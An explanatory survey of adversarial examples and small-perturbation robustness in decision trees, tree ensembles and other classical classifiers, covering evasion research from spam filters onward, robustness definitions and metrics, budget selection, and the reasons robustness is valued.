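# Adversarial examples and small-perturbation robustness in decision trees and other classifiers that are not deep networks

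## What is an adversarial example, and which classifiers have them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or the digits 3 and 7. Researchers had studied adversarial examples in much simpler models for a decade before they became famous through photographs and deep neural networks. Models built from decision trees have them too. This matters because companies now use large tree models to detect fraud and malware, as *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out.

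Suppose a company uses a decision tree to detect traffic from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one operator's control. For some connections, the tree's decision depends only on duration, and those shorter than 2 seconds are classified as malicious. The tree would flag a connection of 1.99 seconds but not one of 2.01 seconds, even if the same hijacked machine sent the same commands both times. The operator could evade detection by extending the connection by a fiftieth of a second. These numbers are illustrative, but *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports tests of this kind of attack on detectors made of many trees. The researchers lengthened botnet connections and padded them with junk data, altering up to four measurements at a time, and even small increases produced traffic that evaded detection.

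The program in this example uses the connection's duration, bytes sent, bytes received, and number of packets. Each of these numbers is a feature, and the whole row of numbers is the feature vector. If there were only two features, we could plot each connection as a point on a sheet of paper. The small digit images used in much of this research have 784 pixels, each of which is a feature, so each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. A classifier divides the space into regions with one answer each, and the decision boundary is the border between regions with different answers. An adversarial example lies just across the boundary from the original input, but the thing it describes still belongs to its original class.

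Any classifier that can give two different answers has a boundary between them, so there are always points that a tiny change would move across it. This is a problem when the boundary is very close to ordinary inputs. For images, "very close" usually means that a person can't tell the original from the changed version, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the idea that way, with a picture of a panda. For a botnet connection, there is no such obvious test of closeness.

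### How the classifiers reach an answer

A decision tree is a flow chart of tests. Each test compares one feature with a fixed threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. A training algorithm builds the tree from the top down. At each step, it chooses the feature and threshold that best separate the classes among the training examples that reach that point. Chen and colleagues observe that most of these algorithms ignore the distances between data points, so the algorithms can place a threshold very close to a cluster of ordinary examples.

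A random forest consists of many trees, each grown from a different random sample of the training data and with a random choice of features available at each step. The forest's answer is the majority vote of its trees. Gradient-boosted trees are trained one after another, each to reduce the remaining errors of the earlier trees combined. Their leaves hold numbers, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees and answers by whether the total is above or below zero. Both kinds of model are tree ensembles. Of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees.

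A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Its boundary is flat, a straight line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Logistic regression and naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, are both linear classifiers, but they differ in how training sets the weights.

The simplest support vector machine (SVM) is also a linear classifier, with its boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Other versions use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, to compare a new input with stored training examples, then add up the weighted scores. With the widely used radial basis function (RBF) kernel, similarity decreases with distance, and the boundary can curve. A nearest-neighbour classifier does little more in training than store the examples. To classify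 a new input, it finds the few stored examples closest to it and returns the class that most of them share.

A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. Its score changes gradually as the input changes, as do the scores of linear classifiers and of SVMs with the usual kernels. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score would move as each feature changes. A tree's score stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Where the score is constant, the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction. This difference largely explains the order in which researchers studied the models.

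### From spam filters to tree ensembles

Spammers had been adding innocent words to their mail for some time before *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) framed the practice as a mathematical problem: given a message and a filter, find the changes that get the message through with the lowest total penalty to the spammer. In a naive Bayes filter, each word moves the score towards or away from "spam" by a fixed amount, so the spammer can add missing words, starting with the most innocent, until the score drops below the threshold. The filter initially missed 94 of 481 spam messages, but it missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A filter designed to counter this particular spammer missed 93, but it was given the exact penalty for each change. The paper left decision trees, nearest neighbours and SVMs to future work.

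In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that a spammer knows everything about the filter. They studied a spammer who could only send test messages and see which got through. They trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Getting a spam message through took a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against the maximum entropy model.

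Evasion research then stayed with linear classifiers and a few other simple boundary shapes for some years, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) recounts, so it remained possible that curved boundaries would be safer. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) gave reason to doubt this. It attacked detectors of malicious PDF files whose features were counts of keywords in the file's internal structure. Deleting an object tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, which the attack chose by gradient descent on the detector's score. Linear SVMs almost always let the file through after 5 to 10 additions. In a linear model the best feature to change is the same from any starting point, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight until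 that feature reached its upper limit. SVMs with an RBF kernel took somewhat more additions to evade.

The neural networks in that experiment seemed much more robust at first. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term, which moved the malicious file towards known legitimate ones, and the attack succeeded far more often. The networks had seemed robust because the first attack was weak. Trees could seem robust for the same reason, since their scores are flat nearly everywhere.

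Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples and made them widely known in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. In one well-known set, the network classified every altered photograph as an ostrich. They also tested linear classifiers, though this is less often remembered. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average change needed to reduce accuracy to zero was 0.062 per pixel for a plain linear model and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers, so the two were about equally fragile by this measure.

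A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) objected that readers were treating adversarial examples as a defect of deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". They trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

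Researchers turned to tree ensembles last, and Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph knew of only one earlier paper on the subject when they wrote *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016). They worked out how to compute the smallest change that flips an ensemble's answer, and found random forests and boosted trees extremely easy to evade on a digit task. The same year, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) presented an attack on single trees that looks for a nearby leaf with a different answer and changes the features that separate it from the input's leaf. In 2019, Chen and colleagues still thought it necessary to argue against the belief that trees are safer because they are not smooth. They fooled XGBoost models of 200 trees with changes that look like faint noise.

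### Random noise and poisoned data

Real noise does far less harm than an adversarial change of the same size, and linear models show why. Write $w$ for the list of weights and $\eta$ for the list of changes to the features. The score moves by $w \cdot \eta$, the sum of each change times its weight. Suppose an attacker moves each of $n$ features by $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that hurts. If the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by

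$$\varepsilon \, m \, n .$$

For a digit image with $n = 784$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the shift $\varepsilon m n$ is $196m$, although no pixel changes by more than 0.25. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or $7m$, when the weights are of roughly equal size. Choosing the signs therefore gives the attacker a shift 28 times as large for the same $\varepsilon$, and this advantage grows with the number of features.

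The measurements by Szegedy and colleagues fit this. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in a network that misclassified every digit after adversarial changes averaging 0.058. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The derivation is exact for linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it explained neural networks too, arguing that networks behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that claim, with evidence that the adversarial change crosses many separate linear pieces of the network. The explanation doesn't fit trees either, since they have no weights along which many small effects could add up. Moving one feature across one threshold can be enough to change a single tree's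 prediction, and random noise does this only if it happens to push the right feature far enough in the right direction.

An attacker could also plant misleading examples in the training data, which is called poisoning and produces a different model. An adversarial example leaves the model unchanged and alters only an input that arrives after training, so researchers also call this a test-time attack or evasion. Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assumed that the spammer did not alter the training mail. In practice the two kinds of attack can overlap, because many filters retrain on the mail they receive, so a message written to evade the filter can become training data. In a simulation of repeated rounds, the innocent words that spammers had added to their messages stopped helping once the filter retrained. The spammers then dropped those words, and after the next retraining the filter treated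 them as innocent again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including every weight or every threshold and leaf value. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and read the model's outputs but can't see its parameters.

Lowd and Meek showed that a spammer can disguise a message using only a filter's verdicts. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and swaps words between them until the verdict flips, which reveals a word that affects the verdict. The spammer then reduces the number of changes to the blocked message by undoing a change, or replacing two changes with one, whenever the message still gets through. More than half the time, the result was within 17% of the fewest changes possible. With a dictionary of 23,000 words,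 the median attack on naive Bayes used 261,000 test messages, which a mail provider might well notice. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median fell to 25,000, but the disguise needed more changes. These medians exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a first word that affected the verdict, which made up 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for the maximum entropy filter.

Training a copy of the target model is often easier. The attacker collects some inputs, has the target label them, trains the copy on those labels and attacks it with full knowledge of how it works. Biggio and colleagues did this with 100 PDF files, a fifth of the number in the original training set, and evaded the detectors almost as often as when they had the real model. The method relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. *Defense Against the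 Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, adds that the success rate rises as the copy's decision boundary gets closer to the target's.

Adversarial examples can transfer between quite different kinds of model, so a decision tree's lack of a gradient doesn't protect it. An attacker can follow the gradient of a smooth model and use the resulting examples against the tree. In the experiments of *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples made for a logistic regression model, and an SVM misclassified 91.43%. Transfer rates vary, though. When Szegedy and colleagues tested a two-layer network on examples made for three linear classifiers, it misclassified 2%, 36% and 48% of them, and the share rose with the size of the change.

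Query-only attacks give some indication of the danger to a deployed system, where guessing, patience and luck all affect the outcome. They are poorly suited to studying the model itself, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker gave up too soon. Kantchelian and colleagues wanted the worst case for the models, meaning the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so they put no limit on what their attacker could know. An attacker with less information can't find a smaller change.

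## How is robustness to small input changes defined and measured?

A classifier is ε-robust at an input if no change of size ε or less alters its answer there. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the input, $\delta$ for the list of changes to its features and $\|\delta\|$ for the size of those changes. The condition is

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

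The number ε is the perturbation budget, and a test at one budget gives only a yes or a no. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, work with the point at which the yes turns into a no. They call it the minimal adversarial perturbation:

$$r^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y_0 ,$$

where $y_0$ is the correct class, which the classifier does give for the unchanged input. Suppose a tree flags connections shorter than 2 seconds, and a botnet connection lasts 1.5 seconds. Then $r^*$ is 0.5 seconds, and the tree is robust there at a budget of 0.4 but not at 0.6. Someone who can answer the yes-or-no question at any budget can also find $r^*$, by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it.

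With trees, there may be no smallest successful change. If the test in the tree were "2 seconds or less", the attacker would have to go past 2 seconds, but any amount past it would work. $r^*$ is then the size that successful changes can approach but not reach. Kantchelian and colleagues handled this in their program by stepping 0.0001 past the threshold.

### Four ways to measure a change

Most of the literature uses one of four distances:

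$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|,$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

If an attacker raises one feature by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the change has size 2 in L0, 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L∞.

An L0 limit lets the attacker change a few features by any amount. Kantchelian and colleagues allowed changes to 28 of 784 pixels when they generated altered digits for training, because 28 pixels are too few to make a 2 look like a 6. An L1 limit caps the total change, which the attacker can put into one feature or spread over many. L2 treats a concentrated change as larger than a spread-out one with the same total: moving one feature by 0.4 has size 0.4, but moving four features by 0.1 each has size 0.2. An L∞ limit applies to each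 feature separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once. Shifting every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.25 has size 0.25 in L∞, 7 in L2 and 196 in L1, so a value of ε can't be interpreted without knowing which distance it refers to. L∞ is useless for yes-or-no features coded as 0 and 1, because every change has size 1.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and threshold term $b$, there is an exact formula for $r^*$, which Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove for L1, L2, L∞ and the distances between them. The size of the score, $|w \cdot x + b|$, is divided by

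- the largest absolute weight, for L1
- the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, for L2
- the sum of the absolute weights, for L∞.

With weights 3 and 4 and a score of 1.4, $r^*$ is 0.35 in L1, 0.28 in L2 and 0.2 in L∞. The L1 attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight, while the L∞ attacker changes every feature by the full budget.

Switching distances therefore multiplies every $r^*$ of a linear classifier by the same factor, so the inputs that are easiest to attack in L1 are also the easiest in L∞. This need not hold for curved or stepped boundaries, so a tree can be fairly safe in one distance and fragile in another. Even the ranking of two linear classifiers can change with the distance, because each has its own factor. Risse and colleagues give an example in which one classifier is better at every budget in L∞, but the other is better over a range of budgets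 in L2.

A model that is robust in one distance can be weak in another. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on examples with a few altered pixels. The resulting model was the most robust of their models in L0, but it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees in L1, L2 and L∞. The same can happen with neural networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared 20 networks on small colour photographs, most of them trained to resist changes in one particular distance. The network that came first in L∞ was 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in L2.

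### A changed answer or a wrong answer?

The definition of ε-robustness above is about whether the answer changes, but the definition of an adversarial example is about whether the answer is wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. Write $c(x)$ for the true class of the original input and $x'$ for the changed input. An attack might count as successful if

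- the answer changes: $f(x') \neq f(x)$
- the answer differs from the original input's true class: $f(x') \neq c(x)$
- the answer differs from the changed input's true class: $f(x') \neq c(x')$.

All three definitions agree if the classifier was right about $x$ and the change was too small to alter the true class. Researchers often assume both, which is reasonable when a photograph that the classifier recognised is altered only faintly. The definitions can disagree when either assumption fails.

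The definition of a successful attack matters when the classifier already gets an input wrong. If success means a changed answer, $r^*$ is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, which could be large. If success means a wrong answer, $r^*$ is zero, because the attacker doesn't need to change anything. A program that answers "legitimate" to every message is therefore perfectly robust under the first definition, although it catches no spam.

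Changing an input can also change its true class. Suppose the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, as in the problems Diochnos and colleagues studied, and an input is truly positive when its first two features are both 1. A classifier that has learned exactly this rule never makes a mistake, so it has no adversarial examples under the last definition. Under the other two, an attacker succeeds by changing the first two features of the all-zero input to 1, even though "positive" is then the right answer. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the last definition for this reason. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that robustness under this definition usually can't be measured, because nobody has labelled the changed inputs.

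Most experiments avoid the first problem by starting from correctly classified inputs. Kantchelian and colleagues define evasion as any change of answer, but they tested it on 100 digits that all of their models had classified correctly. The definition in Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, is also about changed answers, and they call the share of inputs at which a model is ε-robust its adversarial accuracy. Read literally, that would include inputs that the model gets wrong and goes on getting wrong. The usual meaning of adversarial accuracy, and the one used from here on, excludes them:

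$$\text{adversarial accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of test inputs with } f(x) = c(x) \text{ and } r^* > \varepsilon}{\text{number of test inputs}} .$$

This still takes for granted that a change within ε leaves the true class alone, so whether the number means anything depends on ε.

### Turning many inputs into one score

Each test input has its own $r^*$, and there are several ways to summarise these values. Suppose two models classify the same five test inputs correctly. Model A's $r^*$ values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, and model B's are all 0.10.

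| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.05 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Mean $r^*$ | 0.186 | 0.10 | A |
| Smallest $r^*$ | 0.01 | 0.10 | B |

B is the better choice for someone who expects attackers to make changes of up to 0.05. All of these figures are correct, but the mean would mislead that person because A's high mean comes from three inputs that were never at risk from changes that small.

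Risse and colleagues prove that the ranking of two classifiers by robustness can reverse any number of times as the budget changes. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers, both with perfect standard accuracy, such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. They also found reversals in published neural networks. On the same colour photographs, with changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range per colour value, one network misclassified 38% of images and another 43%. With changes of up to 8/255, the first misclassified 92% and the second 73%. Both budgets are common in work on neural networks.

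The obvious remedy is to report adversarial accuracy at every budget, as a curve that falls from the standard accuracy towards zero. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this, though it plotted error, which rises with the budget. Researchers were slow to take it up. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results at a single budget and only five covered the range of budgets thoroughly. The main public ranking of robust image networks still uses one budget for each distance measure, according to Scionis and colleagues. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of their 20 networks moved at least five places in rank.

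Curves are harder to rank than single numbers, so people go back to averages. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses the mean $r^*$ over the training inputs. Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve, which is much the same measure. For model A the curve is at 100% up to 0.01, at 80% up to 0.02 and at 60% up to 0.30, so the area is 0.01 + 0.008 + 0.168 = 0.186, exactly the mean $r^*$. (Inputs that the model misclassifies before any change count as zero.) They then divide this area by that of a hypothetical model whose $r^*$ at each input is the largest among the models compared. If sorting the inputs by $r^*$ gives the same order for both models, A scores 85% and B 45%. This score avoids the need to choose a single ε, but it ranks A above B, just as the mean does. Scionis and colleagues accept that the area doesn't show whether a model is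 robust to small changes or large ones, and they advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application.

### What an attack or a proof can establish

In practice, $r^*$ is not known in advance and has to be computed. Any budget above zero allows infinitely many possible changes, unless the features can take only certain values.

An attack tries some of the possible changes. If it finds one of size 0.05 that fools the classifier, then $r^*$, the size of the smallest such change, is at most 0.05. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size can fool the classifier. If it proves safety up to 0.03, then $r^*$ lies between 0.03 and 0.05. The classifier is then known to be safe at a budget of 0.02 and unsafe at 0.06, but its safety at 0.04 is unknown. Some verifiers compute $r^*$ exactly, but for tree ensembles this can take a very long time.

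A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a change it didn't try might still work. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 looked safe until a better search found changes that worked.

For boosted trees it is possible to see how far off an attack can be, because Chen and colleagues ran an attack, an exact method and their own faster verifier on the same models. The attack used only the models' answers. These are averages over 500 inputs, in L∞, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1:

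| Dataset | Attack (upper bound) | Exact $r^*$ | Fast verifier (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 |

The attack's estimate of the average $r^*$ is almost right on the breast cancer data but about 35 times too large on web spam, and the attack's output gives no sign of the error. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on boosted trees trained to be robust and found that the attack also understated the improvement on web spam. Robust training raised the attack's estimate from 0.027 to 0.048, slightly less than double, while the exact average rose about twentyfold, from 0.00076 to 0.015.

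The same logic applies to accuracy at a fixed budget. Adversarial accuracy is at least the verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs proved correct within ε, and at most the share that survives an attack. If a model classifies all 100 test inputs correctly, a verifier proves 70 of them safe and an attack defeats 10, then adversarial accuracy is between 70% and 90%, with the other 20 inputs undecided. Chen and colleagues proved 78% of test digits safe at a budget of 0.2 for a robustly trained ensemble, so no attack within that budget can bring its adversarial accuracy on that test set below 78%.

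Large image networks are usually too big for exact verification, so researchers run several attacks on them and keep the smallest successful change for each image. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one network appeared safe on 20.3% of its test images at the usual L2 budget. Scionis and colleagues used a larger set of attacks and more queries to the network, which reduced this to 15.5%. The true figure may be even lower. They write that a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the usual tests don't distinguish the two.

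Comparing two models on attack results alone is risky because these results give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network if an attack that takes little compute already makes it look worse than an established network did under the full set of attacks. More queries can only make the new network look worse, as they say, but a better attack might also lower the established network's accuracy. We can be certain that one model is more robust than another at a given perturbation budget only if its verified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack.

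### Choosing ε

Risse and colleagues write that certain budgets have become customary for each dataset (0.1 and 0.3 in L∞ for handwritten digits, for example), but that, as far as they know, nobody has justified them. They suggest considering how far apart the classes are. Among the 10,000 handwritten digits they checked, the two closest images of different digits are 0.88 apart in L∞. For photographs of German traffic signs, the smallest distance between classes is only 0.07. A budget of 0.3 may be sensible for the digits, but with the same budget on the traffic signs, an attacker could turn a picture of one sign into a real picture of another.

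The limit is stricter than they say. If two pictures of different signs are 0.07 apart, the point halfway between them is within 0.035 of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Adversarial accuracy must then be below 100% for any budget of 0.035 or more. The distance between classes can therefore be used to rule out budgets that are too large, but the right choice among smaller ones depends on what attackers can do.

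How features are scaled matters as much as the size of the perturbation budget. Researchers commonly rescale each feature so that its smallest value in the data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. If connections in the data last from 0 to 1,000 seconds, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 10 seconds. If the data also included one connection of 10,000 seconds, the same budget would allow a change of 100 seconds. It might also allow a change of a million bytes in another column, and there is no reason to think that change would be as easy to make or as harmless as the change in duration. Chen and colleagues scaled their datasets this way to make the results comparable, but equal budgets then represent only equal shares of each feature's range.

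A tree's measured robustness depends on how its features are scaled, which is easy to overlook because rescaling a feature doesn't change the tree's predictions. If durations are measured in milliseconds instead of seconds, the training algorithm multiplies its duration thresholds by 1,000. The tree gives the same answers and has the same standard accuracy, but any $r^*$ that depends on duration alone is 1,000 times as large.

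Gerlach and colleagues found that earlier work on trees had also picked its budgets arbitrarily, and they proposed a procedure to replace the guesswork. They start from the share of a model's correct answers that an attacker can overturn within ε, which they call the adversarial success rate:

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{adversarial accuracy}(\varepsilon)}{\text{standard accuracy}} .$$

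The aim is to find the L∞ budget at which this is 10%. The search goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary random forest on 80% of the data. It serves as a surrogate for the models to be tested later. Robust training would be circular here, since it might depend on the ε that the search is supposed to find.
2. Guess a value of ε. For each remaining input, use an exact solver to find out whether a change within ε can fool the forest.
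3. Calculate η. If it is too high or too low, use the results so far to estimate a better ε and try again.
4. Stop when η is close enough to 10%, or when two successive bounds on ε are almost equal.

The program stores the smallest successful change it has found for each input, so it doesn't have to solve every case again. Gerlach and colleagues chose 10% by judgement. They wanted changes small enough to escape notice, and they cite studies in which detectors caught up to 98% of attacks on tabular data.

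The procedure sets the budget at the value of $r^*$ that a tenth of the forest's correctly classified inputs fall below. This measures how fragile an ordinary forest is on the data, not what an attacker could do or how far an input can move before its true class changes. If the forest is very fragile, the budget is very small, and later models face an easier test. The resulting budgets vary by a factor of about 400. The last column of this table is calculated from the median accuracies in a later experiment by Gerlach and colleagues, who tuned new forests for both standard and adversarial accuracy.

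| Dataset | ε found by the search | Correct answers the later forests lost at that ε |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 4% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 11% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 10% |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 29% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.0033 | 1% |
| IEEE-CIS fraud | 0.00015 | 87% |

The last column would be close to 10% for every dataset if the budget were a stable property of the data. It is close to 10% for wine and ionosphere, but for the fraud data, a budget meant to overturn a tenth of the correct answers overturned nearly nine-tenths of them, possibly because many inputs there have almost the same tiny $r^*$, so a slight difference between forests moves most of these values across the budget.

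On the Adult, German credit and fraud data, surrogate forests with deeper trees also gave smaller budgets, while the number of trees made little difference once there were enough of them. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that one could run the search on a forest with a tenth of the trees, provided they are about as deep as those in the final model. This made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

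## Why treat robustness as a mark of a good classifier?

There are four common reasons to want a classifier to be robust. Attackers may profit from fooling it, a fragile model may have learned the wrong thing, the input data may contain measurement errors, and people with nearly identical records ought to get the same decision. The right perturbation budget depends on which of these reasons applies. They also call for different tests, so a model can pass one and fail another.

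For all four purposes, robustness is not enough on its own. Even adversarial accuracy, which counts only correct answers, can be high for a program that always gives the same answer. Suppose 1% of card payments are fraudulent. A program that calls every payment legitimate never catches a fraud, yet its adversarial accuracy is 99% at every perturbation budget. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes a common measure of robustness, the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and on perturbed ones. For this program, the gap is zero. A robustness score therefore means little without evidence that the model can tell the classes apart, and when one class is rare, that evidence must include separate results for each class.

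### Attackers who profit from mistakes

Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors benefit when a classifier makes a mistake, and they choose what to send it. An error that occurs on one in a million random inputs matters a great deal if an attacker can find and exploit it every day, so security requires a worst-case measure. ε-robustness is one, but it also assumes the attacker starts from a given input and can change it only slightly.

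Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, attacked that assumption. In well over 50 recent papers on defences, they found nearly the same rules: the attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most ε in one of the usual distances. They then looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. They sort attackers by what the altered or invented input still has to do:

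| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given input | No convincing example |
| Keep the content of a given input | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Look like an ordinary input | Getting a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Carry a certain payload | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

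Attackers often don't need to keep their changes small. Someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. Malware authors can rewrite their whole program, and some already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, which would be much easier than the subtle alteration that papers on defences often mention.

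Gilmer and colleagues also tried some unsubtle attacks on a neural network for handwritten digits, which was the best known defence at the time against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only background pixels, the network failed on every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries. Both kinds of change far exceed the 0.3 limit, but neither changes which digit the image shows.

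If a classifier makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, an attacker can keep submitting unmodified inputs until one is misclassified. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increase the error rate on such inputs, which makes this attack easier.

They exempted some older research from their criticism, including work on spam that limits the number of changes and gives a realistic reason for the limit. Some attacks on tree models also have realistic limits. A botnet operator has to keep the commands working and a fraudster has to get the money, so neither can change the input arbitrarily. But these attackers are limited by the effort or money each change takes, and a change that takes little of either may be large in L2 or L∞.

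A model is insecure if a small change defeats it and an attacker can make that change in practice, even if the attacker could also have made larger changes. But a model that withstands all small changes may still be insecure.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues on one point and set out his view in a separate subsection. The others thought that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the amount of space rarely matters. For security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether they can be repeated and whether many models share them. He also thought it too optimistic to assume that no attacker will ever come, and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from one. If attackers send a share $p$ of the inputs, the overall error rate is

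$$(1-p)\,e_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,e_{\text{attack}} .$$

Suppose an ordinary model misclassifies 1% of ordinary inputs and 90% of attacks, while a robust model misclassifies 3% and 30%. The robust model makes fewer errors overall when attacks make up more than about 3.2% of inputs. The paper reproduces a real comparison between three neural networks, one undefended and two robust. One robust network was better than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and made only the assumed kind of change. The other robust network was not the best choice at any share of attacks.

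The formula counts all errors equally, which a company may not want. Losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one advertisement through, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, and a successful fraud may do more harm than either.

### A sign that the model has learned the wrong thing

Kantchelian and colleagues cared about small changes even where nobody attacks, because they expected a good learning algorithm to be hard to evade as well as to generalise well, meaning to perform well on inputs it wasn't trained on. They wrote that if a tiny change can flip the answer, this "shows a defect in the generalization ability of the model". They took this as a hint that the type of model is unsuitable or that training did too little to keep the model simple.

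The argument for robustness rests on the premise that inputs very close together nearly always belong to the same class. If so, once a person has labelled an image as a 6, every image within a small enough distance is also a 6. We can then test the classifier on images that nobody has looked at, whereas an ordinary test set covers only the inputs that someone collected. This is a reason to want robustness around ordinary, correctly classified inputs, against changes too small to alter the true class. The argument applies whether or not anyone could make those changes in practice.

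Kantchelian and colleagues found that a classifier can have this kind of fragility even when its test accuracy is high. Their random forest misclassified about 4 of 1,990 test digits, and none of the other models did better. They had tuned all the models on those same digits, so the error rates are probably a little too low. Yet the forest and the boosted trees were the easiest models to fool. This could mean that testing failed to reveal a serious defect, or that fragility has little to do with generalisation, since the forest generalised as well as any model they tried by the usual measure.

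A fragile forest can generalise very well if "generalise" means accuracy on new digits from the same source, because the specific changes that fool it hardly ever occur by chance. Its fragility is evidence of poor generalisation only if we also want correct answers on inputs that people would find easy but the source rarely produces. That is reasonable to want, but it goes beyond the usual guarantees of a learning algorithm.

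Fragility can also be a consequence of ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues cite an earlier result on an artificial, high-dimensional dataset, where even a small error rate implies that typical inputs lie close to a misclassified one. Neural networks trained on that data were about as robust in L2 as their error rates allowed, yet an attacker could reliably find errors in a network that misclassified fewer than 1 in 100 million inputs. On such data, the only way to make a model much more robust is to reduce its already tiny error rate, so fragility doesn't show that someone chose the wrong type of model. However, nobody had shown that the same tight relationship holds for real images.

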